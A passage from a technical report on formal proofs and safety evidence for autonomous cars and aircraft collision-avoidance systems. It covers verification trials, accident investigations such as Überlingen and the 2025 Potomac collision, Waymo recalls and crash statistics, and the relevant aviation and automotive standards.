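A car could satisfy the guarantee by braking all the time, so the rate of needless interventions matters as much as the absence of crashes. Pek and Althoff measured this rate on a 17 km route in and around Munich, which a human drove four times in commuter traffic on one afternoon in March 2019. They later ran the verification on the recordings, treating the driver's current control input as the plan. They report results from the drive with the most interventions.

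In that drive, the software verified 6,056 of 6,157 plans. It would have intervened in the other 101, or 1.64 percent. The team examined each case by hand.

| Cause | Cases | Team's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | Needless |
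| Numerical solver failed | 14 | Needless |
| Another vehicle drove off the map into a car park | 7 | Needless |

A drive took 23 minutes on average, so the software checked a plan roughly every 0.2 seconds. The 54 needless interventions therefore add up to about 12 seconds of driving. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would hardly have noticed it, though a driver close behind might well have.

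Whether an intervention counts as needless depends partly on the definition. The team classified the 18 cases of uncertainty as justified because a safe car has to allow for what it cannot measure well. If an intervention is justified only when there was danger on the road, those cases may be false alarms, and the number of needless interventions could rise from 54 of 101 to as many as 72.

Some causes are much easier to fix than others. Missing right-of-way rules caused most of the needless cases. Engineers can add these rules, but the car would then rely on other drivers giving way. The human driver caused the 26 cases of following too closely, and a planner that kept its distance would avoid them. The uncertainty comes from the sensors, and a better proof would not reduce it.

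### A proved safety controller beside ACAS X

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks* (May 2016), Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues turned a proof into a second controller that runs alongside ACAS X, to counter unsafe advisories like those Jeannin and colleagues had found in its table. They used the proof assistant Coq and a formula for vertical manoeuvres that their group had proved correct, and tested the controller in simulation with run 14, then the latest version of ACAS X.

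The safety controller has a library of seven plans, each a sequence of one or two advisories. One plan is to descend at 1,500 ft/min or faster for a second and then at 2,500 ft/min or faster, with five seconds allowed for the pilot to react. Every second, the controller checks whether any plan would still be safe if started a second later. If so, it does not intervene in ACAS X. Otherwise it favours advisories that belong to a safe plan. If no plan is safe, it picks the one with the largest guaranteed vertical separation. It influences ACAS X through the online scores, one of the options that Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers.

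The first test simulated 12,109 encounters, all passing through situations where ACAS X had given bad advice although a safe advisory existed. The theorem rules out near mid-air collisions as long as the sensors are as accurate as the proof assumes, and none occurred in the simulation.

The team then simulated the noise that the ACAS X developers used for tuning, which was much greater than the proof allowed for. ACAS X alone had a near mid-air collision in about 90 percent of these encounters. With the safety controller added, the rate fell to about 45 percent, and the safety controller alone did even better. The safety controller also did not make the system reverse its advice between climb and descend more often, which pilots dislike.

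A false assumption about sensors raised the collision rate from zero to nearly half. This was partly due to a fault in the tracking software, which calculated the horizontal distance to the other aircraft from the straight-line distance between the two. The calculation became unstable at close range. In one encounter, the true horizontal distance shrank from 600 to 500 ft within a few seconds, while the estimate jumped from 50 to 800 ft, wrongly suggesting that the danger was passing. The developers made the tracking more stable in later versions. The proof could not have revealed this fault, because it took the distance as given.

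For the second test, the team drew 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic and kept the noise.

| System | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|
| TCAS II | 278 |
| ACAS X, run 14 | 169 |
| ACAS X with safety controller | 163 |

In this test, the safety controller's improvement is only 3.6 percent. The reported standard deviations are 2.5 per million for ACAS X and 2.3 per million with the safety controller, so the difference of 6 per million could be partly chance. Kouskoulas and colleagues attribute the smaller gain than in the first test to the choice of encounters, because the traffic model contains very few situations in which the safety controller helps. If the model is accurate, those situations are rare and the gain is small. But the model's data come mostly from flights that were nowhere near a collision, so it may well underestimate how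 often those situations occur just before a collision.

### From the tested conditions to public roads

The rates measured in these trials depend on the conditions the researchers chose. The Munich drives covered 68 km in total, on one route and one afternoon. If an assumption, such as a minimum tyre grip, had held for the whole distance, the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths would show with 95 percent confidence only that the assumption fails less than once every 23 km or so. That bound would apply only to similar roads and weather.

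Broken assumptions are much more common than deaths, however, so a fleet can measure their rate with far less driving. Showing that an assumption fails less than once in 10,000 km takes about 30,000 km without a failure, and a monitor in each car can record any failures. The driving has to include ice, darkness and heavy traffic in realistic proportions for the measured rate to apply to public roads. The result carries over to a new version of the planner more easily than a crash rate does, because tyre grip, for example, does not depend on the planning software.

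A count of model violations omits those the monitor cannot detect, such as an obstacle the sensors missed. A low count also does not show that the controller can handle everything the model allows. In the highway study, ordinary traffic without hard braking did not violate the model, which allows cars to brake hard but does not require it. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the network-controlled car crashed in nearly every run.

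## Accidents and crash statistics from systems in service

Vehicles in service crash under conditions that researchers did not choose, and the investigators' findings usually show what a proof would have needed to include to be relevant to the accident: another assumption, another safety property, or a component that the published proofs leave out. None of the accidents below was a failure of verification. The airliners carried TCAS II, while the machine-checked proofs about advisories concern ACAS X, and no published machine-checked proof appears to cover the software in the driverless cars.

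### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport and an Army helicopter flying down the Potomac collided about 280 ft above the river, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blames organisations. Its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes a helicopter route that ran directly beneath an approach path, with nothing to guarantee separation. In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy adds that one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. The helicopter crew had said they could see the jet and would keep clear of it. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter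 blocked the instruction by pressing a microphone key.

The jet's TCAS II worked as designed. It gave the crew a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") 19 seconds before the collision. It could not follow with a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, because TCAS II blocks all of these below 900 ft in a descent and 1,100 ft in a climb. The helicopter carried no TCAS, and no rule required it to.

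According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the altitude limits exist because the first systems issued resolution advisories to landing crews about aircraft waiting on the ground to take off. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the limits have not changed. FlightGlobal (2026) instead attributes the limits to the risk of abrupt manoeuvres close to the ground, which better transponders do not reduce.

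MIT Lincoln Laboratory replayed the encounter for the NTSB to find out what other equipment would have done. It ran each configuration at least 100 times, each time with different sensor errors. The simulation left out the aircraft's dimensions, so it counted near mid-air collisions, about one in ten of which is an actual collision.

| Simulated change | Risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
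| TCAS II on the jet, advisories allowed down to 300 ft | More than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, advisories allowed down to 300 ft | More than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, limits on the jet unchanged | More than 50% lower |

The pilot model alone makes these gains plausible. Suppose an airliner is descending at 600 ft/min when it receives an advisory to climb. Its crew react after five seconds, then pull up at g/4 until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min. About ten seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is 100 ft above its original path.

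Unless its limits were lowered, ACAS Xa would also have given the jet's crew no resolution advisory, because it has the same limits as TCAS II. Wagner (2026) reported to the Board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ACAS Xa would have issued the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS II. The extra time makes no difference in the simulation, because the simulated pilots do not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory, and real pilots are trained not to. A real crew might have used the time to look for the helicopter. A cockpit display that receives other aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts would have helped them more, because it would have first alerted them 59 seconds before the collision and shown the helicopter's direction and distance.

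The helicopter crew had tablets that could have shown a traffic alert 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets could not play sound from the tablets, and Army pilots told the NTSB they did not watch the screens while flying low.

All these percentages describe a single encounter. The runs do not show how many needless advisories a 300 ft limit would cause at a busy airport, which is presumably why the NTSB asked for an evaluation before any change.

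### What a proof about the Washington encounter would need

The safe regions defined by Jeannin and colleagues can be used to check whether a given advisory is safe, but over the Potomac there was no resolution advisory to check. To cover that case, a proof would have had to treat the altitude limit as part of the controller and require the system to issue an advisory whenever one could still prevent a near mid-air collision. TCAS II lacks that property below 900 ft, so a model checker would quickly find a counterexample. The designers knew about this gap and accepted it to reduce nuisance alerts.

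A proof could be more useful for the replacement. If advisories continue down to 300 ft, the ground becomes a second obstacle and an instruction to descend is rarely safe. ACAS X accounts for the ground in its online scores, but the existing proofs omit those scores.

Other assumptions in those proofs would also have failed. The first ACAS X theorems assume that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, but the jet had just turned onto its final approach, and the helicopter began to move left in the last few seconds. The proofs also assume that both heights are exact. The helicopter's altimeter sent its height to the transponder in steps of 100 ft, so rounding alone could make the reported height wrong by about 50 ft, half the vertical distance that defines a near mid-air collision.

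### Regulators and Congress after the collision

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations, several of them to the FAA about collision-avoidance equipment. It recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new airliners and as a retrofit on existing ones, and that it evaluate lower altitude limits and make them compulsory if they prove safe. It also recommended that helicopters in Class B airspace, the controlled zone around the busiest airports, carry ACAS Xr once its standard is complete.

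The ACAS Xa standard dates from 2018, but the NTSB found in January 2026 that no aircraft was using the system in service. In FAA studies, it improved safety by 20 percent and reduced alerts by 65 percent compared with TCAS II. Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for European airspace, and Europe did not recognise the standard until March 2025. The FAA has certified no new TCAS designs since March 2022, but manufacturers may keep building existing ones indefinitely, and no US rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

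Congress took up two competing bills. The ROTOR Act would require aircraft to receive ADS-B broadcasts wherever they must already send them, as the NTSB wants. The House's ALERT Act is weaker, according to a section-by-section comparison by the NTSB. It orders the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS Xa but leaves the next steps to a committee of industry and labour representatives. For most of the aircraft it covers, it requires equipment "capable" of receiving the broadcasts but does not require that the equipment be used. Its provisions on ACAS Xr exclude military aircraft, so they would not have applied to the Army helicopter.

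### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 ft on crossing courses over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. According to the timeline published by the German accident investigation agency, the BFU, one member of the Tupolev's crew noted that the system "says 'climb'", and another answered that the controller "is guiding us down". Both aircraft descended about 1,100 ft and collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

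The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL simulated the accident for the BFU and found that the advisories followed the design of TCAS, and that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had obeyed. Maintenance work had put the controller's radar into a fallback mode without the on-screen conflict warning. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU also criticised ambiguous international rules for pilots, which national authorities and manufacturers interpreted differently. It quotes the BFU as saying that the TCAS philosophy "provides only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it.

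Some formal work on TCAS existed by then. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington ran a model checker on part of the written requirements for an earlier version. The 1997 hand proof by Lygeros and Lynch assumed that the two crews would receive opposite advisories, as they did at Überlingen. But a guarantee of this kind also holds only if both crews follow their advisories.

A proof that covers the accident cannot assume that both crews obey their advisories. The Tupolev was the intruder from the Boeing's point of view, and it manoeuvred vertically. The ACAS X games of Cleaveland and colleagues allow for this as long as the intruder's acceleration stays within a limit. The Boeing's system could still have prevented the collision after the Tupolev began to descend, but a flaw stopped it from doing so.

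### The flaw in the reversal logic

TCAS can reverse an advisory from descend to climb, or from climb to descend, if an encounter develops badly. The Boeing's system did not reverse its advisory. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that version 7.0 gives no reversal while two converging aircraft remain within 100 ft of each other in altitude. If both descend from the same height at the same rate, they stay within 100 ft until they meet, so the rule prevents the reversal they need.

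A reversal takes effect quickly. If two aircraft are descending at 1,500 ft/min and one is ordered to climb instead, it gains 100 ft on the other 7.3 seconds after the order. This assumes the pilot model for follow-on advisories, a three-second reaction followed by an acceleration of g/3. EUROCONTROL's simulation for the BFU found that CP 112, a change engineers had developed before the accident, would have produced a reversal for the Boeing, and that the separation would have been sufficient if its crew had followed it.

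The problem was identified in 2000, before the collision, according to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010). The reversal logic of version 7.0 had been based partly on engineering judgment, according to *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009), and experience in service led to its re-examination. A near collision over Japan in 2001 involved the same flaw, and FlightGlobal reported that researchers had found eight other cases in Europe over a five-year period.

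The correction became part of version 7.1, which monitors whether aircraft are complying with their advisories and can reverse those advisories within 100 ft (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). It also replaced "Adjust vertical speed", which crews often followed incorrectly, with "Level off". Independent teams validated the changes in simulations using recorded traffic from Europe, Boston and New York.

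Simulation had already exposed many faults in earlier versions. Chludzinski (1999) reports 639 simulated encounters under version 6.04A in which both pilots responded properly and still had a near mid-air collision. Lincoln Laboratory sorted them into 30 groups and studied one example from each while version 7 was being prepared. This improves the logic for the kinds of encounter simulated, yet version 7.0 still went into service with the reversal flaw. Because two aircraft descending side by side are a very simple counterexample, an exhaustive check would probably have found the flaw, but only if it allowed for an intruder that disobeyed its advisory.

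A proof would not have shortened the years between finding the flaw and correcting it in aircraft. The jet in the Washington collision still had version 7.0 in 2025, although the NTSB notes that the differences between versions did not affect its simulations.

### Tempe and San Francisco

The two best-known driverless-car accidents began with mistakes that no distance formula covers. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 m away and traveling at 44 mph. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 32 m to stop from that speed.

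The software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It classified the pedestrian variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. These were errors of perception and prediction. A theorem that assumes a correct list of objects with correct velocities would still have been true, but it would not have covered these errors.

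The next error was a rule that delayed hard braking for one second after the software recognised a danger, which in this case happened 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers wanted the rule to prevent needless emergency stops. The car proofs would have exposed only this part of the accident, because their models let a car brake at every control cycle. A one-second delay makes the safe gap considerably longer, as in the example of lost radio messages, and code that keeps the shorter gap fails the proof. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

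In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Under RSS it would probably not have been responsible for that impact, because she entered its path too late for it to avoid her. After the car stopped, its software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 ft. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

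The dragging injury happened after the crash, when the theorems no longer applied. Their invariant is that the car can still stop in time, which is false once it has hit someone. A proof about what the car may do next would need a model in which a person can be under the car, and a sensor that can detect this. Without such a sensor, the only action that is safe after every collision with a person is to stay still, which leaves a stationary car in traffic.

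### Waymo's recalls and investigations

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several software recalls since late 2025. US law requires the company to describe each defect to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, so the filings are a useful record of errors.

| Date | What the cars did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | Rule for when to move again |
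| Spring 2026 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | Rule chosen after detecting the water |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Perception, and the ranking of hazards |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving in them | Not yet corrected when Waymo filed |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | Response to manual signals |

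A car can do nearly everything in this table while keeping a safe distance from every other vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing on construction zones, gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the zone, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better proofs cannot fix a recognition failure. The second cause is a conflict between rules, which formal methods are good at finding. If one rule forbids entering a closed lane and another requires the car to leave a lane with a hazard in it, an attempt to prove both will reveal the case where the car can leave only by entering the closed lane. The engineers then have to decide which rule takes priority.

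The school-bus rule is simpler. Once the car has stopped for a bus, it stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in. The Isabelle group's formal traffic rules have the same form, and a monitor could check recorded drives against the school-bus rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that responded to the bus but moved off too early. Waymo's first correction seems not to have worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began to re-examine the correction in November 2026, for 2,895 vehicles, because most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo had reported no collisions with the buses.

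The error with the officer also concerns when the car should move again. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), that recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from its view. A model of this situation has to include what the car remembers, because the right action depends on a signal its sensors no longer detect. Most models in the car proofs contain only current positions and speeds.

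Freeway closures have been the most persistent problem. Waymo finished updating its cars on 29 June 2026, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways because they had entered active construction zones. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

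One investigation is closely related to distance keeping. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026), it was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The NTSB is also investigating.

The relevant assumption is how fast a hidden person may be moving when they appear. Suppose a child emerges 2 m to the side of the car's path, and the car must stop before the child reaches it. The car reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If children move at no more than 2 m/s, the limit for pedestrians in the BMW trial, the car may drive at 5.4 m/s, or 12 mph. If they can run at 4 m/s, it may drive at only 2.4 m/s, about 5 mph, past every parked vehicle that could hide a child. Few cities would accept that on all streets,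 but the "reasonable assumptions" of RSS surely include a running child outside a school at drop-off time.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

The recalls describe individual errors but do not show whether the cars are safer than human drivers overall. The best independent comparison so far is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles that human drivers covered in the same places over the same period. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 68 percent fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

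| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, on a small sample |

The count relied heavily on judgement. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers report only about half of all crashes. IIHS therefore read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and estimated which ones an ordinary person would have reported. It kept 22 percent of them, including 64 that involved a Waymo car driving itself.

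At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 200 such crashes. If crashes are independent, the true reduction is between about 59 and 75 percent, allowing for chance alone. The advantage would disappear only if IIHS had wrongly excluded more than 130 Waymo crashes, which seems unlikely. The comparison may even understate Waymo's advantage, because many people do not report crashes that they should. The differences between cities are less reliable. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's weaker result may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

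Rear-end crashes are the crash type closest to what the car proofs cover. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other vehicles ran into them from behind 40 percent less often. A safe-distance theorem does not guarantee that second reduction, because it constrains only the following car. So a fleet without a published proof already keeps its distance far better than people do. The remaining errors, at least those in the recalls, mostly involve matters that the published proofs do not address.

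Fifty million miles is too few to say much about deaths. A fleet with the 2025 human-driver rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would have a 58 percent chance of driving 50 million miles without a death. The data also end in 2024, before all the construction-zone incidents in the recall filings and before several software updates.

Unlike a proof, a crash rate includes failures that nobody foresaw, such as a sensor missing an obstacle or a rule that nobody wrote down. But it is an average over past roads, weather and software, and it leaves out dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash, such as going through a closed lane when no road crew is there.

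The assumption of independence is also weaker for a fleet than for human drivers, because every car runs much the same program. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A fleet can therefore have a good record over millions of miles and then meet a situation in which many of its cars fail together. A proof covers such a situation in advance if the model includes it.

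Average crash rates are not available for other companies, because operators must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate for either.

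## How industry, standards bodies and regulators use proofs

Researchers publish more proofs about autonomous machines than they used to, but few vehicle makers appear to rely on one. Azaiez and colleagues surveyed 181 papers and found that 31 (17 percent) combine several formal methods, up from 13 percent in an earlier survey in 2019. Papers that verify learned components such as neural networks have also become more common since 2018, though at most six appeared in 2024.

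These numbers describe research on land, water and aerial robots. The survey does not record how many of the results reached deployed code, and its comparison of tools is still to come. A rise in papers is weak evidence about products, because companies may ignore published proofs or keep their own private.

Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code costs so much that companies rarely use it in production. Darren Cofer of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace reports, in an abstract on the page of CAV's verification workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), that large technology companies now use formal methods at scale, while barriers remain for defence and aerospace firms.

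Engineers have used the tool Astrée to prove that two production Airbus components contain no runtime errors, such as division by zero. This property is much narrower than those in the aircraft proofs, since a program can run without such errors and still give the wrong advice.

### A lane-change planner under daily checks

The most detailed account of formal methods applied to the car industry's own code comes from Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. The behaviour planner in their highway driving system decides when to brake, accelerate or change lanes. Engineers wrote tools to extract a model of the logic from the part that decides on a move to the faster lane, which is more than 1,000 lines of C++.

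A model checker combines that logic with a simulated three-lane road. Once a second, each car other than the planner's may pick any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s², begin a lane change or abandon one. The model rules out only moves that would leave the planner's car unable to avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking immediately.

The checker found two ways the planner's car can crash. In the first, the planner tracks only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car pulls out, the planner accelerates as if the road were clearing, although a car farther ahead is braking hard. Tracking any fixed number of cars would not remove the fault, because a longer queue can reproduce it. In the second, the planner's car and a car two lanes away both move into the empty lane between them, because the planner monitors only the neighbouring lanes.

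The engineers reproduced both crashes in a simulator running the full software, so the faults did not come from the extraction. They believe ordinary testing could have found both faults, but with considerably more effort.

They also set time limits to suit daily work: about two minutes for each code change, four hours overnight and five days or more before a release. A search for crashes within a limited number of steps could run overnight even with ten other cars. A complete search was practical with up to about four, though some runs with three or four ran for weeks. Adding more than two other cars never revealed a new kind of fault. Developers without verification training could maintain the notes that link the code to the model, but larger changes needed an expert. The checker kept returning the same crash until somebody fixed it, which made it harder to find others.

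The trial ran alongside development, on unfinished versions of the planner. It found faults but did not produce a proof of the real planner. The engineers repaired a 100-line imitation of the planner and proved that it would not cause a crash through its own fault. They say it is unclear what such a proof means for a car on the road, because the model assumes perfect sensors and moves in one-second steps.

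### Checking the code of cruise controllers

An extracted model may differ from the code it came from. Researchers working on adaptive cruise control avoided that risk by checking the C code itself. They first computed a region of speeds and distances in which the car can stay at least 5 m and one second behind the car ahead. They then used a checker to search that region for any state in which the code commands an acceleration that would take the car outside the region.

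Of four common designs, only a controller that solves a small planning problem at each step, with more than 5,500 lines of code, passed every check. The other three were a simple proportional controller, a neural network with 30 neurons, and a formula that traffic researchers use to imitate human drivers. They failed because they braked too weakly behind a car that was braking at full force. The driver formula had passed with the smallest region and failed only with larger ones, so a controller can pass because the region is too small to include its faults.

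If this check fails, the car may no longer be able to keep the required gap, but it won't necessarily crash. The controllers were simulation versions, and the checks took minutes on an ordinary workstation. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) extended code-level checks to lane keeping. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes work at BMW that applied a model checker to the logic a vehicle control system uses to arbitrate between competing commands.

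### Where the labour goes

Few projects publish the number of hours they took. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) reports them for a NASA study of an airliner's autopilot model. The model had no written requirements, so the team assembled them from federal regulations and Boeing 737 training manuals. The team began with 88 requirements and ended with 20 properties that a model checker could handle.

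| Task | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Building tools | 0.50 |
| Preparing the models | 0.50 |
| Finding the properties | 0.25 |
| Stating them in the model's terms | 0.50 |
| Writing down assumptions about the aircraft's physics | 0.50 |
| Splitting hard properties into parts | 0.25 |
| Running the proofs | 0.20 |
| Preparing a safety case | 0.50 |

The safety case in the last row is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

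The proofs took about 6 percent of the effort. The checker took two seconds on average to prove the properties it could handle directly. It failed on others after five hours, and the team had to divide those by hand. Early runs exposed errors in the model. For example, some autopilot components kept issuing commands while switched off, and the pilot's manual inputs did not override the autopilot on all three axes. Both errors arose because the modellers had left parts out, so they were faults in a research simulator, not an airliner.

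Work with proof assistants divides differently, because people have to build much of the proof, as the VeriPhy team did in Isabelle.

### The credit a proof earns in aviation

A proof about an aircraft's collision-avoidance system can support two separate claims: that the logic is good and that the equipment carries it out correctly.

Committees decide whether the collision-avoidance logic is good. RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish the logic in the standard, as pseudocode for TCAS and as program code for ACAS X, so manufacturers do not design their own. According to Katz and colleagues, the design team reports simulated safety and alerting figures to the committees. The main safety figure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Developers tuned ACAS X against such figures for 15 months, and ACAS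 Xa flew around the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation. The machine-checked proofs about the score table helped the designers find faults, but Katz and colleagues do not describe any approval step that depends on a proof.

The manufacturer then has to show that its equipment implements the published logic, and proofs can formally count as evidence. The software standard is DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, one of which is to show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

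A supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some of these objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. They must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and justify each assumption. A proof about source code counts for the compiled program only if there is evidence that the compiler preserved the property. Some tests remain compulsory because analysis alone cannot establish that the program works on the actual processor. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on the A380 before the supplement existed.

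The C functions for ADS-B positions suit DO-333 because they have a short, exact specification. The ACAS X theorems fit it poorly because DO-178C starts from requirements that the aircraft's designers have already set, and the wider safety assessment covers whether those requirements keep two aircraft apart. FMAS (2026), a yearly workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems, still lists using formal results as evidence for regulators among the field's key challenges.

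Europe is still developing its guidance on machine learning. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a concept paper on systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained network behaves stably, and it studied them in a joint project with Collins Aerospace. A network that steers an unmanned aircraft out of the way without a pilot's approval would probably belong to a more autonomous category, which the 2024 paper does not cover.

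### What the automotive documents require

| Document | Subject | Role of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | A recommended method at the two highest risk levels |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera misreading a scene | Evidence about scenarios that the developer has modelled |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a driverless product | One kind of evidence, with its assumptions open to challenge |
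| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about how other road users behave | A list of the assumptions that a safety model should include |

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at risk levels ASIL C and ASIL D, but does not require it. It recommends semi-formal methods more strongly, and developers can choose other methods if they justify the choice. *Model Checking AUTOSAR Components with CBMC* (2021) overstates the role of proofs when it describes the standard as requiring "(semi-)formal verification" at ASIL D, the highest risk level.

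ISO 21448 matters more for driverless cars, because a car can cause a crash while every component works as specified. It requires developers to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios, both known and unknown. A proof can rule out a known scenario completely. It can also expose an unknown one, as happened with the double lane change at Bosch and Cariad, but only if the model includes everything the scenario involves.

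IEEE 2846 lists the quantities that a safety model should bound, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but sets no numbers. The developer or the regulator must choose values such as the minimum braking rate on a wet road. UL 4600 requires the developer to argue, with evidence, that the whole product is safe, and to keep measuring in service whether the argument still holds. A monitor that records each violation of a proved model's assumptions would supply such measurements.

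One United Nations rule contains a distance formula much like the ones in the car proofs. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. If another vehicle cuts in, then under certain conditions the system has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s this is 2.0 seconds, or 40.3 m. The safe gap G gives the same distance for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² and keeps its speed during a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. A developer could therefore prove that an idealised controller complies. Approval nevertheless depends on audits, track tests and drives in traffic. UN experts have also drafted a general regulation on automated driving, for a vote in 2026, which relies on a safety case, an audited management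 system and reports from vehicles in service.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Mobileye wants a formal rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), to set the limits for the car's planner. The best argument for this design is that a theorem about the rule still holds after a software update, while each update makes earlier test miles somewhat weaker evidence.

Testers have better tools than plain mileage, but these also leave gaps. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) generated tests from the structure of the planner in Baidu's Apollo driving system and found more bugs than the tools it was compared with. Its tests covered only 63 percent of the planner's decisions. Aviation's Level B requires developers to test every decision in the code or explain why they cannot.

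Waymo has argued since 2023 for a safety case that combines many kinds of evidence, including simulation, road data, hazard analysis and engineering process. NVIDIA similarly describes safety evaluation as statistical evidence that no "single silver-bullet technology" can provide. The best argument for this approach is that a car's remaining errors are mostly not in its distance rule. Waymo's recalls concerned school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes, and a crash rate includes such errors even if no one anticipated them.

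Those who favour a formal core can reply that the theorem reduces what statistical testing has to cover. If the planner is provably safe for a correct list of objects, testing can concentrate on whether the list is correct. Mobileye tries to make that testing practical with two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. If each system misses something important once in 10,000 hours and the misses are independent, both miss in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, and the company can check each system separately with far less driving.

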